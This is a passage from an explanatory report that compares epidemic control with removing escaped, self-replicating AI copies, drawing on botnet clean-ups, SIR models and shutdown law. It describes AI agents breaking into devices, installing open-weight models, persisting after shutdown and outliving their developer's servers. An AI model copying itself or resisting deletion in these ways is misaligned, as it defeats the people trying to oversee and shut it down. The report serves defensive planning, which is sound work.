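Defenders can use AI to find security holes before attackers do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, found and fixed 271 in a single version while testing the AI model Mythos Preview. Mozilla concludes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

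Outside companies like Mozilla, that condition often fails. Of the 5,087 holes that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November, it knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Anthropic sent many of the reports without an outside check, so some of the other holes may be false alarms, and some projects may have fixed holes without announcing it. A released patch also protects only the users who install it. In June, Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the holes had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its figures.

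The speed of patching is limited by the people who have to do it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious security hole found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some of the volunteers who maintain open-source software asked the company to slow down its reports. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 holes in three weeks. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the wider problem, which is that the number of reports is rising while the capacity to deal with them stays fixed. This has forced some bug-reporting programmes to close.

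Defenders have two advantages. They can search software before releasing it, so that some holes never reach a user's machine. They can also get early access to the strongest models, as about 50 organisations did with Mythos Preview while Anthropic kept it from the public. Anthropic expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, so such a head start is temporary and helps only if the patches reach people's machines before it ends.

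The gap in security between machines will probably grow. A browser that updates itself could become very hard to break into, while an old television box stays as vulnerable as on the day it was sold and faces more capable attackers. If a worm had an R of 3 among the household devices it could use, and owners then patched only 30% of those devices, its R would still be 2.1, however well protected other machines were.

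Defenders may be able to protect some of these devices without patching them. *REFN* trains AI models to write network filters, which block an attack before it reaches the machine. Installing a filter caused about one-eightieth as much disruption as installing a patch, mainly because nothing had to restart. An internet provider could in principle use such filters to protect thousands of television boxes whose manufacturer had gone out of business. However, the filters in the study were for known vulnerabilities, so an AI using a new one could still get through.

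## Treating patients compared with deleting AI copies

Doctors have to fight a pathogen without killing the patient. Technicians have more freedom with an infected computer, because they can erase everything on it and set it up again.

### When treatment slows an epidemic

Treatment can save many lives without slowing the spread of a disease. In 2020 researchers found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. But most patients are past their most infectious days by the time they need a ventilator, so the drug had very little effect on R.

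A drug could even make an epidemic grow faster by keeping patients alive while they are still infectious. R is b/g, and g, the rate at which patients stop being infectious, includes deaths. Suppose patients infect 0.2 people a day and stay infectious for five days on average, so R is 1. If a drug kept them alive but infectious for eight days on average, R would rise to 1.6. Doctors should still give the drug, but they would have to isolate patients for longer.

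HIV drugs save lives and stop transmission. They keep the virus from copying itself, and within about six months the blood usually contains too little virus for a standard test to detect. An international trial called HPTN 052 followed 1,763 couples in which one partner had HIV. Some of the infected partners started treatment immediately, and others waited until their immune systems had weakened. Immediate treatment cut transmission within couples by 96%, according to results published in 2011. Later studies followed couples in which the drugs kept the virus undetectable and found no case of one partner infecting the other through sex.

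The HIV epidemic continues because the drugs work only for people who take them, and many people pass the virus on before they know they have it. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimates that 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were on treatment in 2024, and that 1.3 million people caught the virus that year.

### The virus that stays behind

HIV also survives in people whose treatment is working. The virus inserts its genes into the DNA of the immune cells it infects. Most of those cells soon die, but a few become dormant with the viral genes still inside them. Doctors call these dormant cells the latent reservoir. The drugs only stop the virus from copying itself, so they have no effect on the reservoir. If the patient stops taking the drugs, some of the cells become active again, and the virus usually returns to the blood within a few weeks.

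The reservoir shrinks very slowly. Janet Siliciano and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the number of dormant cells halves about every 44 months. At that rate, a million cells would take

44 × log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 877 months,

or 73 years, to fall to one. Treatment therefore has to last for life.

A handful of people have got rid of HIV completely, nearly all of them after a stem cell transplant for cancer. Doctors destroyed most of each patient's immune system and replaced it with a donor's, which in most cases was resistant to HIV. The transplant can kill the patient, so doctors don't offer it to people whose only problem is an HIV infection that drugs already control.

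A technician can do the equivalent of that transplant on a computer in an afternoon, by wiping the disk and reinstalling everything from clean copies. This doesn't require finding each file that an intruder changed. If it fails, the owner can buy another computer.

Some computers are more like patients, because their owners can't do without them. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a post by a specialist in industrial cybersecurity, describes factories and other essential sites that still run very old versions of Windows. When these sites start monitoring their networks, they often find 10 to 70 different worms, some more than a decade old. The machines are too old for modern security software, and removing them would be dangerous and expensive. According to the post, badly handled clean-ups have almost put companies out of business.

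### Deleting a copy

To delete a copy that carries its own weights, responders must first find the machine it runs on, perhaps through another computer the copy has contacted. They then need permission from the machine's owner or a court.

The next step is to disconnect the machine and stop the model, but the machine may start the model again. The malware PlugX, described below, adds an entry to the Windows settings so that it runs whenever the computer starts, according to a court filing cited in NTD's *FBI, DOJ Delete Chinese Malware From Thousands of US Computers*. A technician who ended the program but left that entry in place would have to end it again after the next restart.

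Then the technician erases the weights. Deleting a file usually just marks its space on the disk as free, and the contents stay there until the computer writes over them, so wiping the whole disk is safer. The weights are easier to find than ordinary malware because they are so large. A 20-gigabyte file that nobody remembers installing would stand out on most office computers. If the model is split across fifteen television boxes, as in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, wiping one box would stop the whole copy until it could replace the missing part.

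Before reconnecting the machine, the technician has to fix the security flaw the AI used to get in and change any passwords it could have read. Otherwise another copy may soon end up on the machine.

Copies of the AI in backups are easy to forget. A company that backs up its servers every night may have saved the AI's weights and the program that starts it. Restoring that backup would also restore the AI, so the company needs a backup from before the break-in. If the break-in went unnoticed for ten days, the company could lose ten days of work.

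Recovering from the other kinds of escape takes fewer of these steps, because they leave no weights on other people's machines. The machines' owners only have to remove agent programs, scripts and accounts.

### Erasing software on other people's machines

A company can wipe its own computers without permission, but police need legal authority to erase something from thousands of other people's computers. US judges have granted that authority. Since 2016, federal court rules have allowed a single judge to authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more court districts.

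In 2023 the FBI used a court order to delete malware called Qakbot from infected computers, according to the nonprofit security group Shadowserver. The FBI also used a court order to delete PlugX, malware that a hacking group paid by the Chinese government used to steal information from businesses, governments and dissidents. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the machines infected with PlugX, and French police had taken over the system by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete its files, stop running and remove itself.

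The FBI first tested this command to make sure it affected nothing else on a computer. The US Justice Department says that a court in Pennsylvania granted the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. Sending the commands took about five months, and the whole effort took sixteen months from the discovery of the server.

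It is hard to tell whether the FBI cleaned nearly every infected machine or only a small share. NTD reports that PlugX had been in contact with more than 45,000 US internet addresses since September 2023, over ten times the number of machines cleaned. But internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so one computer can appear under many. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) warns that a count of addresses can be wrong by a factor of ten within days.

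The warrants covered only computers in the United States and let the FBI act before the owners knew. The Record reports that the authorities were able to delay public disclosure until January, and the FBI then notified owners through their internet providers.

European police went further in 2021 against Emotet, malware that criminals used to install other malicious programs. They replaced it on servers in their own countries with a file they had written, and infected computers in any country then downloaded that file as a routine update. Some security specialists were uneasy. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes the security company Malwarebytes on the "thorniness" of police using a botnet to distribute code.

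Both operations worked by taking over a channel through which the malware already accepted commands or updates. An AI copy might not have such a channel, in which case police would have to break into each machine or persuade its owner to clean it.

Having an open-weight model on a machine doesn't show that the machine is infected, because a hospital or a student could have downloaded the same file for ordinary work. A command to delete the file wherever it turned up would destroy their copies too, so police would need evidence of how it got onto each machine. This problem didn't arise with the PlugX malware, because nobody had a legitimate copy.

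### What happened after botnet clean-ups

Nobody has yet had to clean up AI copies that carry their own weights and spread by themselves outside a laboratory. The closest precedents are botnets, groups of machines infected with the same malware and controlled together. Past botnet cleanups show how well people clean machines that belong to thousands or millions of different owners.

The best-documented example is Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008 through a hole in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Every day, each infected machine checked 250 new web addresses for instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses, then registered or blocked them before the attackers could use them. This mostly worked, although two small mistakes in March 2009 let the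 attackers update some of the machines.

The attackers had lost control of most of the botnet, but the worm was still on the machines. It had turned off Windows updates and blocked security websites, which made it harder for owners to remove. Asghari and colleagues used records of the infected machines' daily calls to track the clean-up in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by a steady percentage each year. The last two columns below show what would happen if those percentages continued.

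| Countries | Yearly fall in infections | Time to halve | Time for a million to fall to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 23% | 2.7 years | 53 years |
| Median | 37% | 1.5 years | 30 years |
| Fastest | just over 50% | 1 year | 20 years |

Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after defenders took control. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that worked through internet providers to tell people their machines were infected and help them remove the worm. Infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. They even seemed to be disappearing more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran Windows XP, one of the versions the worm could infect. Much of the decline may have come from people throwing away old machines.

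In the median country, owners removed about 0.13% of Conficker infections a day. The AI copies in the earlier worked example doubled every three days, so defenders would have to remove them about 180 times as fast to keep their number level. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who dealt with Conficker, because providers may have seen no reason to bother their customers about a worm that its creators had abandoned, and would probably do more about an AI that was actively causing harm. But the neglected machines were still a danger. Between 6% and 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also had Conficker, depending on how Asghari and colleagues counted.

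Removal can be much faster when a single command reaches every machine, as in the Emotet operation. Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In January, a police file cut them off from the criminals. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports that another file uninstalled the malware from roughly a million computers on 25 April. German police said that just over 50,000 infected systems had connected to their servers, so it is unclear how many machines the command cleaned.

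The uninstall also apparently left Emotet's program file on the disk. Malwarebytes found that the uninstall removed the settings that started Emotet, so it would no longer run, but failed in its attempt to move the file. For an AI, the equivalent would be shutting down a copy without deleting it.

Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after police had taken its servers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* explains that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on computers again. Emotet had once helped to spread TrickBot, and the file police used to uninstall Emotet did not remove other malware, so TrickBot acted as a reservoir. The new Emotet was smaller than the original, but by March 2022 it had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence*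 (2022).

### Television boxes that arrive infected

BADBOX 2.0 is a closer match for the household devices in Anthropic's experiments, because it infected cheap Android television boxes. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) reports more than 10 million infected devices. Criminals installed the malware in the factory software before the boxes reached their buyers, so a factory reset may not remove it.

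German authorities took over the control servers of the original BADBOX in December 2024. After researchers described BADBOX 2.0 in March 2025, defenders blocked more than 500,000 of its devices from their control servers, and Google sued the operators that July. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reports that Shadowserver has since redirected the traffic of nearly 3 million BADBOX devices to its own servers. The malware stays on these devices, but it can't receive commands from the criminals.

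Other criminals may have been able to use the remaining boxes. In January 2026 the operators of a rival botnet, Kimwolf, shared a screenshot that suggested they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel (Krebs on Security, 2026). In November researchers described a rebuilt version, BADBOX 3.0, which sent about 40 billion fake advertising requests a day at its peak. The security company HUMAN says it has disrupted this version too, but expects the operators to adapt again (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

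The surest remedy would be to replace the boxes. At $55 each, ten million would cost $550 million, which is little compared with the cost of a pandemic. But somebody would have to find the owners and persuade them to give up a box that still played their films. The new boxes would also have to be safer. Earlier in November, Google and its partners had dismantled another botnet, XCPE. In *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), Google accuses the manufacturer Videostrong of building the back door itself. The back door was in more than 1.3 million boxes, according to *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (Arntz, 2026).

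### Cut off but still infected

Two other large operations in 2026 also cut machines off without cleaning them. In March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets totaling more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes seizures of web domains and servers but no removal of malware from the devices. The operators of Kimwolf, one of the four botnets, had recovered from earlier pressure in late 2025, when they set up new control servers and gained hundreds of thousands of machines within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals move deeper into networks, hiding in edge infrastructure*.

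The second operation, on 31 August, was against the Sality botnet, which had survived for 23 years because it had no central server to seize. Its machines passed instructions to one another, and each kept a list of others to contact. The security company CrowdStrike put false entries into those lists until the machines lost touch with each other and with their operator. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that Sality controlled up to a million machines at its peak. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that only just over 15,000 were still connected when the operation began.

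CrowdStrike's success suggests that a network without a centre can still be vulnerable through the way its members find each other. AI copies that shared work or passed messages could have the same weakness. Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that the company believes the botnet can't recover. Martin is more cautious because the operator is still free and might try to build another. The 15,000 machines remain infected until their owners clean them, and Shadowserver is working with internet providers to reach those owners.

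Cutting an infected machine off from the malware's operator is a reasonable way to deal with ordinary malware, which does little without new instructions. Cutting off AI copies that depend on a model running elsewhere would work about as well, but a copy that carries its own weights can work out its next step on the machine where it runs. Defenders would have to stop it there or disconnect the machine completely, and millions of owners can take a long time to act, as they did with the Conficker worm.

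### Where the weights survive

Even cleaning every infected machine might not get rid of the AI. If the copies ran an open-weight model, anyone could download the model again, as could any agent still running. The download site could remove the file, but people who already had it could share it. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte in total, so they would fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

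An unreleased model is easier to contain, but it also exists in many copies. *The Closing Window* points out that training keeps copies of the weights on many chips at once and saves checkpoints along the way. Somebody could restart any of those checkpoints. OpenAI's staff had reason to worry about this when they found one still running ten days after their first shutdown. The paper also warns that a developer might secretly keep a copy, which would be far easier for it than for an outsider. If a model had leaked to only a few people, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but nobody has solved the separate problem of proving that every copy is gone.

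The law does not yet fill this gap. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all versions derived from it, but only where they were "controlled by a developer". An earlier draft had alarmed companies that publish their models' weights, because they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. The final wording excluded those copies, and it would also have excluded a copy on a stolen server.

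Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for reasons unrelated to this clause. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

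A broader duty to delete every escaped copy would have to come with new powers, because the developer would need to enter computers it didn't own, which is normally a crime. One solution is to use warrants like the FBI's, with the developer providing technical help as Sekoia did for the French police. But a US warrant would not cover the copy in Finland or India, and the owner of that machine might be the person who released the AI.

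## Natural burnout of epidemics, and whether AI copies would die out

Epidemics can end even when health workers miss many patients, because the pathogen runs out of people to infect. An effort to shut down copied AI systems would probably also miss some copies, on machines that investigators have no warrant to search and technicians never visit. Those copies might die out in a similar way, but that depends on whether the AI can copy itself back onto computers that have been cleaned.

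### How an epidemic burns out

The simplest model of burnout, the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, divides a population into three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infected people can pass it on, and recovered people are immune. The model is a simple version of a theory that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927.

Let S be the share of people who are susceptible and I the share who are infected. As before, b is the number of people each patient would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and g is the share of patients who recover per day. The infected share then changes by

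(bS − g)I

per day. Each infection makes S smaller, so more of a patient's contacts are with people who have already had the disease. Growth stops when S has fallen to g/b, which is 1/R. If R is 2, that happens once half the population has caught the disease.

Infections continue after this peak, because many people are ill at that moment and each still infects almost one other person. Let z be the share of the population that ever catches the disease. Each of those people has infectious contact with R others on average, so the average person has Rz such contacts over the whole epidemic. If the contacts happen at random, the chance of having none is exp(−Rz), and only people who have none escape infection. The final size of the epidemic is therefore given by

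z = 1 − exp(−Rz).

When R is 2, z is 0.797, so about 80% of people catch the disease, even though infections start to fall once 50% are immune.

The difference between the two figures is the overshoot. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues, 2023) proves that the overshoot in this model is at most 29.84% of the population, which occurs when R is about 2.15. A disease more contagious than that infects more people in total, but fewer of them after the peak.

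Letting an epidemic burn out can kill many people. In a city of a million, a disease with an R of 2 that kills one in 200 of the people it infects would cause about 4,000 deaths, nearly 1,500 of them from infections after the peak. Vaccinating half the city beforehand with a perfect vaccine would have prevented the epidemic.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the model with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, a Brazilian city where the virus spread with little to stop it. They estimated R at 2.3, which implies an overshoot of about 29%. In the data, 36% of residents had caught the virus by the peak in late April 2020, and another 30% caught it by mid-August. The overshoot matches well, but the model predicted that the peak would come when 57% had been infected, and that the total would reach 86% instead of 66%. People in a real city don't mix at random, and many probably became more careful.

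A second wave filled the hospitals of Manaus in January 2021, and they ran out of oxygen. A new variant was spreading by then, some people's immunity may have faded, and estimates of how many people the first wave had infected may have been too high.

### Why diseases come back

Births let a disease return even when immunity lasts for life. Measles disappeared from the Faroe Islands after an epidemic in 1781 and returned by ship in 1846, when about 6,000 of the 7,800 islanders caught it. The Danish physician Peter Panum found that none of the old people who had had measles in 1781 caught it again, but nearly everyone else had been born after that epidemic.

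How soon a disease can return depends on R. Suppose births replace 2% of a population each year. After an epidemic with an R of 2, about 20% of people are still susceptible, and that share must reach 50% before the disease can spread again, which takes 23 years. If R is 15, as it can be for measles, the share only has to reach 7%, which takes about three and a half years.

Immunity can also fade, or a virus can change until existing immunity no longer works well against it. *H1N1pdm09 returns*, a study of influenza in the Chinese province of Anhui, explains that people's antibodies against one type of influenza decline while other types are circulating. H1N1 came back there in early 2023, after other types had dominated for two years.

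Some pathogens survive in animals. Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne virus, circulates at a low level in the wild. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the wild strains have mutated three times since the 1930s into forms that spread efficiently among horses and from them to people. An epidemic in 1995 infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia, but researchers suspect it came from a local laboratory, because the virus matched one that the laboratory used for diagnostic tests.

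### The influenza that returned in 1977

The H1N1 influenza of 1977 is the clearest case of a disease returning from storage. H1N1 had infected people from 1918 until 1957, when a pandemic of another type, H2N2, displaced it. Nearly half the people alive in 1977 had been born after H1N1 disappeared.

Influenza's genes change at a fairly steady rate as it spreads, so researchers can estimate how long a strain has been circulating. Wertheim (2010), in *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977*, found that the 1977 virus and its descendants lacked about 27 years of changes. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared one of the virus's surface proteins with the same protein in strains from around 1950 and found that only four of its 566 amino acids differed. The virus could hardly have been spreading among people or animals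 during those years, so somebody had almost certainly kept it frozen.

It is less clear how the virus got out, but Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is more likely than a laboratory accident. An outbreak of swine influenza at a US army base in 1976 had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines, and both China and the Soviet Union were testing vaccines made from live, weakened influenza viruses. Many virus samples from 1977 grew poorly at high temperatures, a trait that researchers gave to the viruses in such vaccines. A leading Chinese virologist privately told an American colleague that the outbreak came from trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. Rozo and Gronvall consider a biological weapon unlikely but do not rule it out.

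They also argue that a single laboratory accident doesn't easily explain why the virus appeared in three parts of northeast China at almost the same time. That argument looks weak because Wertheim estimates that the virus had been spreading for about a year before anyone detected it, which would have given it time to reach all three places from a single starting point. However, Wertheim's method can't date the start to a particular month. The evidence that people had stored the virus is much stronger than the evidence about who released it.

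The disease was mild and mostly affected people aged 26 or younger. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets (76%) fell ill within nine days in early 1978. Putting 76% into the final-size equation gives an R of about 1.9. This figure is rough because some cadets may have caught the virus without falling ill and the academy suspended training during the outbreak.

The returned virus circulated for 32 years without burning out, until a new H1N1 virus from pigs caused the 2009 pandemic. *The Phylodynamics of Seasonal Influenza A/H1N1pdm Virus in China* reports that the new virus completely replaced the old one and had killed more than 123,000 people by the end of 2009. *Global Spatio-temporal Patterns of Influenza in the Post-pandemic Era* found no epidemic of the old virus after 2011. A few later reports of it, including six cases in Poland in 2014, were probably mistakes.

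One explanation is that people who caught the new virus also became immune to the old one. *Epidemiological Studies to Support the Development of Next Generation Influenza Vaccines* describes a hypothesis about antibodies against the stalk of the surface protein, a part that differs little between related viruses. Infection with the 2009 virus increased people's levels of these antibodies.

*ADCC*, a paper on immunity to influenza, reports that laboratories have hardly detected another influenza lineage, B/Yamagata, since the COVID-19 pandemic began, and that the lineage has probably been eliminated.

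### Machines do not become immune

A person who recovers from measles is immune for life, but a cleaned computer is as easy to enter as before unless someone patches it or changes its password. The SIR model, which assumes that recovery brings immunity, therefore doesn't fit a worm very well. A better model has only two groups, susceptible machines and infected ones, and cleaned machines become susceptible again immediately.

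If I is the infected share of the machines a worm can use, then 1 − I is the susceptible share. The infected share changes by

(b(1 − I) − g)I

per day. It stops changing when 1 − I equals 1/R, so the worm settles at an infected share of

1 − 1/R.

When R is 2, half the machines are infected at any time. The outbreak never burns out, because the worm can reinfect machines that have been cleaned.

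| R | With lasting immunity: share ever infected | With lasting immunity: share infected in the end | Without immunity: share infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 0% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 0% | 80% |

Suppose a worm with an R of 2 can use a million machines, and owners clean a tenth of the infected ones each day. Once the number of infected machines levelled off at 500,000, owners would clean 50,000 a day and the worm would infect another 50,000. Counting only the clean-ups could therefore make the defence look more successful than it was.

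Permanently fixing even a small share of the machines would change this. If one clean-up in ten also fixed the vulnerability, the infected population would eventually shrink by about 1% a day, halving roughly every ten weeks. That assumes nobody connects new vulnerable machines, which is unrealistic for cheap household devices. New devices would add potential hosts, as births do in an epidemic.

The model matters most for copies that carry their own weights, because they could persist at this steady level even after their developer shut down its servers.

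### The example of Mirai

Mirai, a worm that appeared in 2016, fits this model well. It infected video recorders, cameras and home routers by trying common username and password pairs from a list of 62. Antonakakis, April and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that it took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. It later peaked at about 600,000, after other people had released new versions.

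Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it but left the password unchanged. CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets* told owners to disconnect the device, restart it and change the password before reconnecting it, because otherwise the worm could soon return.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, measured how soon Mirai reinfects devices after a restart. They infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back on the internet. Mirai returned to six of them. The average time ranged from less than two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage device. The seventh device, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

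The researchers also followed real households that were customers of a European internet provider, and these did much better. When the provider cut infected customers off from most of the internet and told them how to fix the problem, up to 92% were clean within two weeks. Emails alone had no measurable effect. Even among customers who received no warning, 74% were clean within two weeks, probably because people often turn their devices off.

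Surprisingly few infections came back. Of 97 customers whom the provider had cut off, only five had another infection in the next five months. Some had changed passwords or unplugged the device for good, which works like immunity. But most devices belonging to customers who received no warning also stayed clean during the weeks of follow-up, and Çetin and colleagues could not explain why. The model without immunity fits their laboratory devices well but seems to overestimate reinfection in homes.

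Mirai may not have been able to sustain itself. Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 decoy devices to study 300 million attempted infections. It concludes that Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators had not kept infecting new devices from outside, which means R was below 1. Competition between the variants may be part of the reason.

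Operators can keep such a worm going indefinitely. If R is 0.8, each device they infect themselves leads to

1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

infections in total, including the first. If they infect 10,000 devices a day, the worm infects another 40,000. Stopping the operators would end the outbreak, but only if nobody replaced them. The creators of Mirai pleaded guilty in US courts, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, but its code had been public since September 2016. Researchers were still studying active variants in 2023.

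An AI worm with an R below 1 could persist in the same way if someone kept releasing it. It might also be harder to remove than Mirai, because a copy would normally keep its weights on the device's disk, where they would survive a restart.

### Costs, scarce machines and rival malware

Running costs could end some outbreaks. A copy on a hijacked machine pays nothing, because the owner pays for the electricity. But a high bill or a slow machine may lead the owner to look for the cause. A copy that rents a server with eight powerful processors at $16 an hour needs about $140,000 a year to keep running, and more to pay for another copy. It would have to steal this money or earn it in competition with companies that sell the work of newer models. A group of copies that took in less than its rent would shrink as its money ran out.

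A shortage of suitable machines limits the number of copies but doesn't necessarily eliminate them. If only 10,000 machines can run the model and R is 2, the number of copies settles at about 5,000. Very small populations can die out by chance, when owners happen to clean several machines before any of the copies reproduces, but this helps only after defenders have removed nearly all the suitable machines. If R is 2 and copies last ten days on average, a population with only 20 suitable machines would probably die out within a couple of years, while one with 100 would be expected to last more than a million years.

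Rival malware can drive out a worm, much as the 2009 influenza drove out the older H1N1. Mirai shut down competing malware on each device it entered and closed the services that other malware could use to get in. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) describes Mirai's variants as competing in a game of "king of the hill".

In the model without immunity, the worm with the higher R wins. Suppose an AI worm has an R of 2 and a rival that uses the same machines has an R of 3. The rival leaves only a third of the machines free, so the AI worm's effective R falls to 2/3 and it dies out. This works only if the two worms need the same machines. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* notes that successful Mirai variants had found a niche, for example by using a different security hole or targeting devices common in one region. Even if the rival wins, the owners of the machines gain little, since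 they still have an intruder.

### Would escaped models become obsolete?

AI models improve quickly, so an escaped model will soon be worse than the newest ones. In 2024 AI safety researchers argued online about how much protection this gives. Those who doubted the danger pointed out that, to keep up, escaped copies would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with far less computing power. They also thought that a large group of copies would be easy to notice and that the authorities could stop it from paying for hardware.

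Others were less confident about cutting off the hardware. Powerful processors were scattered around the world, and one participant had just rented three servers with eight processors each without proving their identity. Copies could also work in dozens of separate groups, so that finding one would not expose the rest. These researchers mostly agreed that escaped copies could not keep up with the companies. But they worried that if governments slowed AI development because it had become too dangerous, the companies would have to stop improving their models and the escaped copies would not.

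The sceptics answered that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also agree to restrict escaped copies. That seems too optimistic, because inspectors can visit a company's offices and employees, but they would first have to find copies on other people's machines.

Evidence since then supports parts of both positions. METR found in early 2026 that agents could not yet make unauthorised deployments hard to shut down, which fits the sceptics' view. In the copying experiments of 2026, agents broke into machines instead of renting them. This weakens the argument about payment, though the targets were unusually easy to break into.

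An escaped model can survive even when it is far behind newer ones. The Conficker worm lasted for years on neglected machines, long after it had stopped being advanced. A model doesn't need to be the best in the world to guess a TV box's factory password. Obsolescence doesn't remove escaped copies, but it makes them less dangerous compared with newer AI, and it may lower their R if defenders use newer models to find and patch holes.

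Copies can also avoid becoming obsolete. In Palisade's experiments, agents running Claude installed Qwen on the machines they entered, and a later worm could replace its old model with a newer open-weight one in the same way. Copies that use a hosted model are less able to avoid this, because AI companies regularly retire old models. A copy that could call only one hosted model would stop working the day the company retired that model.

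Stored model weights stay exactly the same as long as someone copies them to a new drive before the old one fails. The H1N1 virus returned after about 27 years in storage, and it spread partly because so many people born in the meantime had no immunity. After 27 years, old weights would face better-protected software, which should make them less dangerous. But computers would probably have much more memory, so a model that now needs a data centre might run on a household device.

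## Finding hidden cases and hidden copies, and knowing when it is over

Hardly anyone could have known that the 1977 H1N1 influenza still existed until people fell ill with it. Before declaring an escape over, responders have to look for cases or copies they missed and decide how long they must search without finding any.

### How health workers find cases

Most outbreaks are found when somebody notices an unusual illness. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic in DR Congo, WHO (2026) received an alert on 5 May about an unknown disease in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. Symptoms alone couldn't identify the disease, because early Ebola looks much like malaria. A provincial laboratory ran the standard Ebola test on 20 samples, and all came back negative. The national laboratory then used a different genetic test and found an Ebola-type virus in eight samples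 on 15 May. Genetic sequencing showed it was Bundibugyo virus, which the standard test does not detect.

The first known patient had fallen ill three weeks earlier, and Reuters (2026) reports that WHO later thought the outbreak had begun about two months before it was found. The title of MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) names the weakness. Repeating the standard test would not have helped, because it would have missed the virus every time.

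Once doctors have identified the disease, contact tracers can start work. The December edition of WHO's regular bulletin *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that tracers were following up 79% to 84% of contacts each week, against a target of 95%. When a contact who isn't being followed up falls ill, a new chain of infection can start without anybody noticing. On 2 December the virus was still spreading in 44 health zones.

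Wastewater testing can find infections in people who never see a doctor. Infected people shed some viruses in their faeces, so a laboratory can test the sewage of a whole district at once. This is especially useful for polio, which paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects. In 2022 British laboratories repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, although doctors had found nobody with paralysis. The method shows that a virus is in the area but not who has it. It also sets a higher standard for declaring success. Vaccines Today's *How will we know when polio is dead?* explains that the experts who certify the end of polio must establish both that cases have stopped and that the virus has gone.

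### Why Ebola takes 42 days

Officials normally declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. The count starts when the last patient tests negative for the second time or is safely buried. Symptoms appear 2 to 21 days after infection, so anyone that patient infected should fall ill within the first 21 days. The second 21 days give anyone infected by an unnoticed patient time to fall ill too.

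*A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) collects the rules officials had used for other diseases.

| Disease | Where | Rule for declaring the end |
|---|---|---|
| MERS | South Korea | Twice the longest incubation period after the last patient recovers or dies |
| Cholera | South Sudan | 7 weeks without a new case |
| Yellow fever | Angola and DR Congo | 6 months without a new case |
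| Meningitis | Nigeria | 8 weeks with cases below the alert level |

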